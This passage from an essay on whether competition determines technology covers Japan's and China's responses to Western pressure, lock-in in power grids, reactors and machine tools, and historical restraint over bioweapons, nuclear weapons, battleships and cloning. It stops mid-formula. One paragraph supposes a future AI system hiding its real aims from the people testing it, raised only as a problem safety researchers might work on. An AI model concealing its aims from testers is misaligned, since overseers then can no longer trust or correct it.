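The sea partly explains why Japan could retreat from firearms. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan would have had far less freedom on the steppes of Asia, where invaders could ride in. But the sea had surrounded Japan during the civil wars too, and the daimyo still took up guns within a generation because their enemies were close by on land. The retreat therefore required peace at home as well as the sea, and foreign rivals who were far away or not very interested. Koyama and colleagues rate the foreign threat as minimal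 for most of the period. From the 1790s, Russians were moving into the islands to the north and more British and American ships were coming to seek trade, but these early attempts to open Japan were half-hearted.

### Perry and the Restoration

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy entered Edo Bay with four warships, two of them steamers that could move against the wind. He demanded that Japan open its ports and promised to return for an answer. According to Dafoe, when the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. He came back in 1854 with a larger squadron, and the shogunate signed a treaty that opened two ports to American ships. Further treaties in 1858 opened more ports and took away Japan's right to set its import tariffs and to try foreigners in its courts.

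Koyama and colleagues write that the shogunate "had no choice but to acquiesce". Two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, soon resisted. Men from Satsuma attacked a party of British subjects in 1862, and the following year British ships shelled Satsuma's capital, Kagoshima. Chōshū fought foreign ships in the strait of Shimonoseki, and in 1864 a British, French, Dutch and American fleet bombarded its gun batteries. Both domains survived, learned from their defeats and began to seek Western weapons and training. In 1868 they joined with two others to overthrow the shogunate, which had acquiesced, and restored the emperor as head of state, an event known as the Meiji Restoration.

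Japan's leaders also anticipated the danger more than Dafoe suggests. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, note that they had been worried since Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. Disagreement among the daimyo and a shortage of money prevented any real change before 1853, when Perry's arrival meant that the debate could no longer go on indefinitely.

The new rulers had campaigned on anti-foreign slogans, but once in power they dropped them and copied the West on a far larger scale than the shogunate, whose French instructors had trained only 250 men. In 1871 the Meiji government abolished the roughly 260 domains. By 1873 it had a railway, a national land tax, compulsory schooling and conscription. It modelled its army on France's and its navy on Britain's. It sent several leading ministers to study America and Europe for almost two years, with some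 forty students in the party. Most of the new leaders were samurai, yet in 1876 they cancelled the samurai's stipends, and in 1877 their conscript army defeated a samurai revolt in Satsuma. Japan had adapted well enough to beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, but by then the samurai, who had ruled it for centuries, no longer existed as a class.

### China under the same guns

China came under pressure earlier than Japan. After the Opium War, the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) had to give Hong Kong to Britain and open five ports. It lost a second war to Britain and France in 1860, and ceded 600,000 square kilometres to Russia during that war. China was also far richer than Japan and already had a central bureaucracy. Someone who knew only each country's resources and the pressure on it would have expected China to reform first.

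China did buy and build modern weapons. Koyama and colleagues cite historians who judge that China's Jiangnan Arsenal and Fuzhou Shipyard were ahead of Japan's main naval dockyard until the 1880s, and that China's warships were better armed even in 1894. Japan still won the war of 1894–95. If technology includes the organisations that make machines work, China had adopted only part of it, because it had left the institutions behind its forces largely unchanged. Haym and Motin report that the state collected about 30 million taels of silver a year in 1800 and barely more in 1890. China's first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, lasted only until 1877, when it was torn up amid local unrest.

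Haym and Motin attribute the delay to China's past success. They argue that a state that has long been the strongest in its region comes to believe in its own methods, and that its officials resist replacing them. Japan had been weak since 1600, so it was less attached to its existing ones. Reform also needs leaders who want it and elites who will carry it out. In the 1860s many Chinese conservatives believed that their country had lost only because it had held back. When the emperor announced sweeping reforms in 1898, a conservative coup ended them within months.

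The argument is plausible but partly circular, because Haym and Motin infer deep attachment to old methods from the same resistance to reform that this attachment is supposed to explain. They also make the Japanese elite sound more united than it was. It had just fought a civil war, and some of its agreement came about because one side had won.

Koyama and colleagues look to geography instead. In their model a country is a line, with enemies at one or both ends. A government builds up strength at a base, this strength fades with distance, and its cost rises with its square. Suppose, to take simple figures, that holding a frontier requires a strength of 4, that strength falls by 1 for each unit of distance, and that each base costs 10 plus the square of its strength. In a small country whose centre is 1 unit from each frontier, a single central base needs a strength of 5:

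10 + 5² = 35

Two separate bases, one at each frontier, would cost 2 × (10 + 4²) = 52, so uniting is cheaper. If each frontier is 5 units from the centre, the central base needs a strength of 9 and costs 10 + 9² = 91, while the two separate bases still cost 52. A large country under attack from both sides therefore has a reason to divide its defences, but each region is then tempted to let the other do the fighting.

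This model describes China's difficulty quite well. Britain and France threatened it by sea and Russia by land, and in 1874 two of its senior statesmen argued openly over which frontier to defend first. Haym and Motin object that if geography were decisive, China should have felt more threatened than Japan, which was protected by the sea, and should have reformed sooner. That objection misses the point of the model, which is about how much it costs to respond to a threat, not how frightening it is. A better objection is that geography can't explain why Chinese opinion shifted so sharply after 1895, when the country was nearly the same size as before and still had enemies on both sides.

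*Ideology and Economic Change* (Ma and Rubin, 2023), a preliminary draft, can explain that shift. It defines ideology as people's beliefs about which actions lead to which results. Rulers can usually explain away bad news within their old beliefs, unless it is too blatant. China's rulers could do this with defeat by distant Europeans, but not with defeat by a neighbour that had long borrowed from China. Japan also gave China an easier model to copy. A country that imitates a foreign society has to guess which features matter, and the Japanese had adopted Western clothes and hairstyles along with Western schools. Chinese reformers could instead see what had worked in a culture much closer to their own.

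Ma and Rubin also think that decentralised countries change their beliefs more readily, because local rulers face more competition and can act without waiting for the central government. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū acted on their own in this way in the 1860s. In China, the court announced wide reforms only in 1901, after foreign armies had occupied Beijing. Adapting also proved dangerous to the government, because the reforms created provincial assemblies, which used a mutiny in 1911–12 to declare independence and bring down the dynasty.

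### How much two countries can prove

The two histories support the claim that a weaker society suffers for falling behind once stronger ones can reach it. China lost territory, and Japan didn't regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. But Japan had 238 years between the fall of Osaka and Perry's arrival, and China took almost sixty years from its first defeat to its broadest reforms. Foreign power made the old arrangements harder to keep, while domestic politics determined how long each country kept them and what it eventually changed. A theory of competition alone would have predicted the demand for modern guns, but not that Japan would reorganise its whole state three decades before China tried to.

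It is harder to say why they differed. Japan was smaller, weaker and less centralised than China, so comparing the two can't separate the three explanations. Korea would be a useful third case, since it was small and had long been weak, but had a centralised bureaucracy. It reformed late, and Japan annexed it in 1910, which seems to favour Ma and Rubin. However, Haym and Motin limit their theory to countries large enough to become great powers, and Koyama and colleagues allow that the weakest small states will collapse under pressure, so Korea isn't necessarily a counterexample to either theory.

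Dafoe also chose a case that ended with the arrival of foreign warships. A society that neglected a useful weapon for two centuries without suffering for it would be much less famous, so a search for striking examples would probably miss it. The pressure can return after a very long absence, as it did in Japan, but we can't infer from one case how often this happens.

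## Does competition settle the design of a technology, or only its general direction?

After 1868 Japan's rulers could hardly avoid building a modern army, but they could choose which one to copy. They began with the French model and brought in German advisers in the 1880s. Competition set the general direction but not the details. The same may be true of machines. For example, a country may have to generate cheap electricity but be free to decide how. In three twentieth-century cases, engineers had several workable designs, and we can ask how far the choice between them was due to competition and how far to someone's money or preferences.

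### Britain connects its power stations

By the First World War, Britain had about 600 independent power stations, which ran at many different voltages and frequencies. The alternative was to connect the best of them by high-voltage lines and close the rest. The local systems were wasteful, although they may have suited British democracy, as Thomas Hughes thought. A town that depends on one generator needs a second in case the first breaks down, so half its equipment normally stands idle. Ten such towns on a shared network could share two or three spares, because their generators are unlikely to fail at the same time.

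Parliament created a national regulator, the Electricity Commissioners, in 1919, but opposition in the House of Lords left them with very little power, as IESIS's *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System* explains. The Commissioners complained that poor coordination wasted capital and coal and raised charges, according to *Wonders of World Engineering*. In 1925 the cabinet asked Lord Weir to review the problem, and the Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 set up the Central Electricity Board, which borrowed money to build a national grid and repaid it from sales of electricity.

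Parliament passed the law in peacetime, eight years after the First World War ended, mainly to make electricity cheaper. The date matters because Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the change came in the Second World War, and he presents it as partly forced by a military crisis.

The grid was clearly cheaper than local systems. IESIS reports that it cut spare generating plant from 80 percent to about 15 percent by 1938. It came later than the local systems and replaced them despite forty years of investment in them. But no town could have switched alone, because a grid needs more than one member, and the local systems lasted until Parliament acted for everyone.

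Even then, only part of the system changed. The Board controlled the selected stations but didn't own them. It bought their electricity and sold it wholesale to local distributors. About 560 separate electricity undertakings still existed when the government nationalised the industry in 1948. The industry had to connect its stations to make power cheap, but evidently didn't need a single owner.

Competition also did not require any particular frequency of alternating current, as long as everyone on the network used the same one. Britain standardised on 50 cycles a second and the United States on 60, and both work. Japan has both, because Tokyo bought German generators in the 1890s and Osaka bought American ones. When the 2011 earthquake shut down power stations in the east, the west of the country had plenty of electricity but could send only about a gigawatt across the frequency boundary.

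### How a head start can last

Japan's two frequencies are a case of *lock-in*, in which an early design choice has become too costly to reverse, even if another design would have been better. One common cause is increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. This can happen because users need to connect with each other, as on a grid, or because makers learn to build the technology more cheaply with practice.

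Suppose there are two designs of power station, and the first station of either design costs 100. Each time the total number built doubles, the cost falls by 10 percent for design A and 20 percent for design B.

| Stations already built of that design | Cost of the latest one, design A | Cost of the latest one, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 81 | 64 |
| 16 | 66 | 41 |
| 64 | 53 | 26 |
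| 256 | 43 | 17 |

With equal experience, B never costs more than A. But suppose a navy has already bought sixteen of design A for its own purposes. An electricity company can now buy the seventeenth A for 65 or the first B for 100, so it chooses A, and the next company has even more reason to do the same.

A buyer could still break out of this by ordering B repeatedly. The first three stations would cost 100, 80 and 70, about 55 more in total than three more of design A. The fourth would cost 64, and every later one would save money. If 256 of design A already existed, B would need thirteen loss-making stations, and the extra cost would be about 207. The first buyers would bear this cost while their rivals shared the benefit, so a company under strong competition is badly placed to order B first. It also can't know that B's costs will fall so fast, because nobody has built one.

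A head start doesn't always determine which design is adopted. If the first B had cost 60, the company would have bought it straight away, despite the navy's sixteen.

### A reactor for submarines

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. In the 1950s the main candidates for power stations were light water (ordinary water), heavy water (which contains a heavier form of hydrogen), and graphite cooled by gas. Light water absorbs many neutrons, so it works only with enriched uranium, which the United States was already making for bombs. Britain and France had little enriched uranium to spare and started with gas-cooled graphite, while Canada chose heavy water, because both designs could run on natural uranium.

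Light water reactors now dominate the world nuclear power market. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, writes that experts consider them inferior to other designs, and attributes their success largely to the US Navy's early choice of them for submarines. They suited submarines well, because a submarine needs a compact reactor that can run for weeks under water, and the price of a unit of electricity hardly matters. The navy also tried liquid sodium as a coolant in the submarine *Seawolf*, but the system leaked, and the navy replaced it with light water.

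Cold War urgency then led the United States to use the naval design for civilian power. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity network in 1954, and Britain opened a larger station in 1956. The American government wanted a civilian station quickly, and the one that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 grew out of a reactor project for an aircraft carrier. The electricity industry therefore took over a design that had been selected, through military competition, for its performance at sea.

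In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold "turnkey" nuclear plants, delivered complete at a fixed price. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) found that they lost heavily on fourteen of these (Cowan counts thirteen). Utilities took the low prices as a sign of low costs and ordered many more plants without a fixed price. The study concludes that the market didn't sort the manufacturers' designs by merit, most likely because the actual costs of building and running the first commercial plants became known only after utilities had ordered most of the others. Utilities also had local monopolies and could pass much of the cost to their customers.

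It is harder to say whether light water was the worse design. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and light water was chosen largely for non-technical reasons. But *Economics of nuclear power*, from What is Nuclear, describes about twenty years of American experiments with dozens of coolants, fuels and layouts, including oil, liquid metal and molten fuel, before light water proved reliable and apparently cheap. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Britain kept to gas, and one station it ordered in 1965, Dungeness B, first supplied electricity in 1983. Canada's heavy-water reactors, however, worked well for decades.

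Cowan makes a strong case that light water got a head start for reasons unrelated to cheap electricity. His case that another design would have done better is weaker, because nobody has spent as much on the others. France's decision doesn't settle the question, since American experience had made light water cheaper by then, whatever its original merits.

### Who programs the machine

A machine tool cuts metal into parts, such as gears or sections of a wing. Before automation, a skilled machinist guided it with levers and handles. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) compares two ways of automating this work. In record-playback, which General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed in 1946–47, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine then replayed the tape to make identical copies. In numerical control, programmers used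 the engineering drawing to describe the cutting tool's path mathematically, then converted that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, so nobody had to make a first part by hand.

John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea of numerical control to the US Air Force in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a machine three years later. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on the method. Private firms were much less keen, and up to 1953 only one toolmaker had invested its own money. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to pay for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, when the only complete one was in the university's laboratory. The Air Force also pushed for a single programming language that could guide a tool along five axes. The language was flexible but needed large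 computers and mathematically trained staff. Aircraft companies could afford it because the government covered their costs and added a profit, but many small workshops couldn't and lost access to military work.

Competition with the Soviet Union rewarded fast aircraft, whose curved and very thin parts were difficult to cut. Noble concedes that record-playback couldn't handle the most complex of these parts, and that numerical control was expected to save more on patterns and fixtures. But record-playback was just as accurate on the parts it could make. He argues that managers also rejected it because the machinist who made the tape still controlled the speed of work. In 1946, machinists had led the biggest strike in General Electric's history. One of the company's consulting engineers told Noble that numerical control put management in charge of the process, and defended management's wish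 to have that control.

Rough Type's *The politics of programming* describes Specialmatic, another method that never caught on, even though the trade magazine *American Machinist* praised it. A machinist could program it at the machine, without a team of engineers.

Noble's interviews are good evidence that managers wanted control, since they told him so openly, but weaker evidence that this desire decided the outcome. The subsidy and the demand for five axes would have favoured numerical control even if every manager had trusted his machinists. In *Forces of Production*, his 1984 book on the same history, Noble treats the rejected methods as equally promising, which is hard to reconcile with his concession about complex parts. The book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology.

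Commercial firms were slow to adopt numerical control, which suggests that it didn't cut costs for all of them. Noble puts it at less than 2 percent of American machine tools in the late 1970s, a quarter of a century after the first demonstration. He adds that firms rarely checked whether an expensive machine had paid for itself. Prices then fell as computers became cheaper. Smaller plants had caught up by 1983, when plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of all machine tools and 60 percent of the numerically controlled ones, according to figures in The New York Review of Books. Numerical control may well have become the better method for most work, but for its first twenty years it depended heavily on a buyer who didn't need it to be cheap. Record-playback later succeeded in a different trade, when skilled painters taught spraying robots by guiding the arm through the job.

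The winning design also did not determine who would control the work. At a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers often locked the controls, so a fault in a program at night could leave a machine idle until the programmers came back. Noble found similar machines and products at a weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, where operators routinely corrected and rearranged the programs themselves. They had a powerful union and were all trained in programming. The state owned the factory, so it doesn't prove that a private firm under strong competition could have done the same, but the idle machines at Lynn suggest that locking the controls had costs too.

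### Was the other path ever open?

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that many claims of path dependence, the idea that early choices decide where a technology ends up, are "probably overstated". He thinks some paths were much more viable than others, so heavy early investment in a different one would often have led back to the same place. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that with early investment, electric cars, which people were driving a century ago, might have succeeded five or ten years sooner, but not in the 1920s. Dafoe added the example of neural networks, which researchers knew how to train long before the method had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone would probably have found the method even if nobody had known it before.

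These examples are mostly about when a broad capability becomes practical, whereas Cowan and Noble studied choices between designs that already worked, or nearly did, and whose costs were uncertain. Both views can be right. A large difference in cost overcomes a head start, as it would for a design B that began at 60, but a small one may never do so. Selection between two nearly equal designs could take centuries, and engineers will have replaced both by then.

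The blogger criticalmaas argues in *No True Scotland* that more paths were workable than people assume, and that determinists are too quick to dismiss awkward cases from before the industrial age. The North American city of Cahokia had a large, complex society without writing, and Pacific navigators made charts out of sticks. Such cases show that different designs can meet the same need. They are weaker evidence about which designs would survive direct competition, since these societies had little or no contact with those that did things differently.

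Cowan and Noble show that a rich buyer with unusual needs can decide between workable designs for a generation. They don't show how common lock-in is, because they chose cases whose outcomes looked odd, and a technology that won by being plainly better rarely attracts this kind of study.

### Seatbelts before cars

Someone could use that kind of influence on purpose. *Differential technological development*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is the proposal to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Dafoe's favourite example is the seatbelt. Inventors could have had seatbelts ready when cars arrived, because they didn't need a petrol engine to see that a strap would protect a passenger in a crash. Similarly, researchers might prepare a vaccine before a disease spreads, or make solar power cheap enough that fewer countries come to depend on coal.

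Dafoe thinks the idea is very important but doubts that people can often carry it out. Doing so requires two viable paths, foresight about where both lead, and an effect the market would not have produced anyway.

Viable paths that no one has taken are hard to find, because anyone who knows the next workable step in a technology can build a business on it. If a promising path is still unused, it probably has something wrong with it. This argument is persuasive for products that customers want to buy, but weaker for protection that mainly benefits other people, such as a filter on a factory chimney, because a firm may know how to build one and still have no reason to.

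The political effects of a technology are hard to predict even when the options are well known. Dafoe cites Langdon Winner's argument that nuclear power favours authoritarian politics because it needs central development and heavy security, while wind and solar power let communities run their own supply. Rooftop panels do allow this, but many of today's wind farms are far offshore, and only large companies with access to a national grid can build them.

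The seatbelt meets these two conditions easily. Pilots were wearing belts by the First World War. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design, and American law required belts in new cars from 1968. Yet in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one, and the share rose sharply after states began to require it. The market had not solved the problem by itself, and an earlier invention wouldn't have solved it either, because for most of that time no rule made people use the belt.

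Dafoe's example of work that the market might have done anyway is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Researchers who worried about the safety of advanced AI helped develop the method, which then made chatbots far more useful as products. Dafoe guesses that without these researchers it might have arrived about two years later, when companies needed it. Two years could still matter if other protections had to be ready in that time.

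He nevertheless supports spending more on AI safety than the market would, and advises researchers to choose problems the market will not solve in time. One such problem could be a future system that hides its real aims from the people testing it. Customers have little reason to pay now for protection against a fault that current products may not have. But researchers who start early have to guess what future systems will be like, and may prepare for the wrong ones.

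## When have states and firms held back from a useful technology?

*Restraint* means declining or limiting a technology that one could build and that would bring some advantage. A company that picks one reactor design over another isn't showing restraint, because it still ends up with a reactor. Those who doubt that restraint can last say that people will build whatever gives them an advantage, which could mean that somebody will or that everyone who can will. The answer differs among three kinds of weapon and one group of medical techniques.

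### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all biological warfare and limited American research to defence. The United States had been developing biological weapons for a quarter of a century and held more than 200 pounds of anthrax. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) traces the decision through declassified papers. The defence secretary had asked for a review in April because he expected public criticism. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave the White House studies that described the weapons as risky and of limited use, and the president's science advisers recommended destroying the stockpile. When officials later reviewed toxins, the military chiefs thought only one of those in stock was worth developing further.

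Some experts thought more highly of germ weapons. In 1964 a retired general who had run the American programme claimed that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. But the United States already relied on nuclear weapons to deter such an invasion, and cheap germ weapons would have been more useful to poorer countries.

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but provided no inspectors. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971–72 and that the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a separate biological weapons treaty in 1971. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1973, a year after signing, as a drug and vaccine company that hid weapons work. *Bioweapons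 from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, besides five military ones. Outsiders learned the full scale of the program only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

Two historians of the programme think that Soviet officials increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were still making it, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Wampler suggests that one cause of such suspicions was the news that the CIA had kept a small secret stock, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's order. That news came out in 1975, when Biopreparat was already two years old, so it can only have strengthened an existing suspicion.

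The United States held back from biological weapons through almost two decades in which its main rival, the Soviet Union, cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from its programme, and in 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 of its own citizens. The convention still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring, because it doubted the monitoring would work and wanted to protect its defensive research and its companies' secrets.

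### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Even a small arsenal can deter a much stronger enemy, yet most of the states that looked into building a bomb decided against it. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, Matthijs Maas (2022) estimates that states considered or began roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Only ten states, the present nine and South Africa, have built a bomb of their own, so between two-thirds and three-quarters of the programmes did not produce one.

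States that gave up nuclear weapons or held back from building them had different reasons. West Germany and Japan had American protection. The United States threatened to withdraw its protection from South Korea in the 1970s to stop its weapons programme, and in 1988 it made Taiwan close a reactor after a senior nuclear engineer defected with evidence of weapons work. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s although it was neutral and capable of finishing it. South Africa dismantled six completed bombs around 1990, when the war on its borders was ending and the white government expected to lose power.

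Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors and spies detect a lot of secret work, but Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Detecting a programme doesn't always stop it. After a Soviet satellite found a South African test site in 1977, South Africa closed the site under foreign pressure but still built its bombs. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

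The limit on the spread of nuclear weapons could still weaken. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia has invaded it twice since. In South Korea, polls regularly find that about 70 percent of people want their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

Some states built nuclear weapons, but most of those that could have built them did not. The value of such restraint depends on the danger. If the risk of nuclear war grows with the number of governments that could start one, having nine nuclear-armed states instead of 25 reduces that risk greatly. The same restraint would be almost worthless for a technology that could ruin everyone even if it had only one owner.

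### Ten battleships to six

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building larger battleships, and by 1921 Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the five leading naval powers agreed to scrap ships, build almost no new battleships for ten years, and keep within fixed tonnage limits. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

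Most admirals expected battleships to decide the next naval war. But a battleship's main job was to fight other battleships, so a navy's advantage depended on the ratio between fleets. If one side had ten ships and the other six, doubling both fleets would cost both sides money and make neither safer. A treaty that fixed the ratio could save that money without changing who would win.

The negotiators struggled most over the ratio. Japan's naval planners wanted 70 percent of the American total because of a rule, common at the time, that a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of its size, since a larger fleet fires more shells and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. By this rule, a fleet with 60 percent of the ships has 36 percent of the strength (0.6²), while one with 70 percent has 49 percent. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent because he thought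 the United States would outbuild Japan by far more in an open race. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which are hard to hide because they take years to build, though governments could lie about their weight. No court or inspector enforced the limits, but each power knew that the others could start building again if it broke them. Competition shifted to other ships. The treaty did not cap the total for cruisers, so navies built more of them until a further treaty in 1930, and the United States and Japan converted unfinished warships into aircraft carriers.

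The limit on battleships held for almost fifteen years. By the early 1930s, officers who had resented the 60 percent ratio controlled the Japanese navy, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship more than 80 percent heavier than the treaty had allowed. Japan took great care to hide the size of the ship, which American carrier aircraft sank in 1945.

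### Cloned sheep but no cloned people

In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies. Nobody has shown that a human clone exists. The method was very inefficient. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and the Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers for two healthy births.

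Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. People found out about the births mainly because he wanted them to. No country routinely tests babies for edited genes, so a clinic that kept quiet might never have been caught.

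Anyone who broke these limits on embryo editing had little to gain. Doctors already had a safe way to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child, and couples who carry an inherited disease can usually have their embryos screened instead of edited. A government that hoped to produce better scientists through editing would have to wait some twenty-five years to find out whether it had worked.

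| | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Battleships | Human cloning and heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large was the advantage? | Small for a state with nuclear weapons | Very large | Large, in the view of most admirals | Small, and decades away |
| Who could detect cheating? | Hardly anyone until scientists defected | Inspectors, satellites and spies, with gaps | Any rival, except for exact weights | Hardly anyone, unless a doctor talked |
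| Who enforced the limit? | Nobody | Mainly the United States | Nobody, but rivals could build again | National courts, regulators and funders |
| How long did it hold? | Since 1969 in the United States, never in the Soviet Union | Since 1970 for most states | 1922 to 1936 | No confirmed human clone; He broke the limit on editing in 2018 |
| What kept or broke it? | Nuclear weapons made germs unnecessary, and secrecy made cheating easy | Alliances and pressure kept it, and states that trusted no protector broke it | Savings kept it, and Japan's resentment of its share broke it | Medical risk, law and a lack of buyers kept it, and one ambitious scientist broke it |

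### Longer lists

Maas, who studies law and the governance of AI, argues that restraint is much more common than these famous cases suggest. His list of about 160 possible cases, many of which still need investigation, includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought that Parliament had banned them. Maas thinks that governments held back in a few cases out of real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion, but more often because of cost, political upheaval or quarrels between departments.

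Some cases on the list are better evidence about competition than others. The list includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but villagers there kept their guns. It also includes Project Westford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, which became unnecessary once communications satellites worked. Abandoning a technology because nobody could get it to work, or because something better replaced it, hardly counts as restraint.

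AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power in some countries, deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering (altering the climate on purpose, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight). The group also lists weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible cases but has not investigated them.

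AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, and that infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month earlier. The group attributes the restraint in both cases largely to social norms, backed by regulators. It thinks a drug company that defied medical ethics to infect volunteers would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps gone out of business. Regulators also have a reason to refuse, because they get more blame for a bad approval than credit for a good one. But norms among scientists can change quickly. After a prominent researcher broke the taboo on studying geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

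The group's main doubt about its own cases is over who would have received the money. Much of the benefit of an early vaccine or a cooler planet goes to the public, so any one firm or government may have stood to gain only a hundredth of the total. Competition puts pressure on people through what they themselves gain or lose, so these cases are weaker tests of that pressure than the trillions in total benefits suggest.

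### Small advantages and ready substitutes

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a more general objection in *The future of AI is already written*, which they wrote for Mechanize, a company whose stated purpose is to automate all work. They argue that a technology is easy to limit when something else does the job about as well, as coal and gas do in place of nuclear power. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, and that efforts to prevent one fail whenever its advantage is "quick" and "overwhelming". They accept that regulation may delay such a technology. They also accept human cloning as an exception, but give it little weight because its benefits would take many decades to arrive.

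Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that nothing could prove this claim wrong, because anyone can say afterwards that a technology left unbuilt must not have been decisive. As with Dafoe's theory, the remedy is to judge the advantage before looking at the outcome, in this case by what informed people thought at the time.

By that test, cloning and the American decision to give up biological weapons both fit the objection well. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still built a vast biological weapons programme. Having nuclear weapons as a substitute made restraint easier, but it didn't guarantee that a government would choose it.

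Battleships fit this pattern less well. Admirals in 1922 thought them decisive and had no substitute ready, yet the limit agreed that year held for almost fifteen years. However, the powers were limiting battleships without giving them up, which Barnett and colleagues say is possible.

Nuclear weapons are the most important of the four cases, and the objection is partly right about them. No treaty prevented the bomb's invention, and all five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council built one. But most of the states that considered building one stopped, including some with dangerous neighbours. For many, American protection was a substitute, and the United States offered it partly to keep them from building their own bombs. Drago makes a similar point about renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years until it could compete with coal. If governments can create the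 substitutes that restraint depends on, they can use them to encourage restraint.

None of the four cases shows all the great powers giving up a weapon that each thought overwhelming and irreplaceable. The atomic bomb might have been such a case, but the United States built it in wartime, before anyone could negotiate.

### What the record misses

Cases where restraint failed are better remembered than cases where it succeeded. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but the larger bomb that Teller proposed is little known. Maas adds that when a government abandons a project because of its risks, later readers tend to assume that it would never have worked. Some decisions left no public record. Writing as criticalmaas, he argues that objects can be forgotten in the same way, and gives the example of the giant wooden towers that the Kushan rulers built near modern Peshawar in the second century. They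 were much larger than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down and nothing was left standing.

Secrecy can make restraint look more common than it was. A list of cases compiled in 1985 would have included the Soviet Union, which had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but was secretly running a weapons programme. Secrecy can also hide restraint. South Africa revealed its nuclear weapons only in 1993, after dismantling them, so earlier lists missed both its arsenal and its disarmament. Abandoned projects probably outnumber secret programmes, but most of them mattered little, whereas one hidden programme can defeat the purpose of a treaty. We can't tell from a count of known cases how often restraint succeeds.

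### When holding back has worked

What a state risks by holding back depends on how long a cheat could stay ahead and what that lead would be worth. Suppose that a rival starts building in secret and needs *b* years to finish. The others notice after *d* years and then need *r* years to match it. The rival is ahead for

d + r − b

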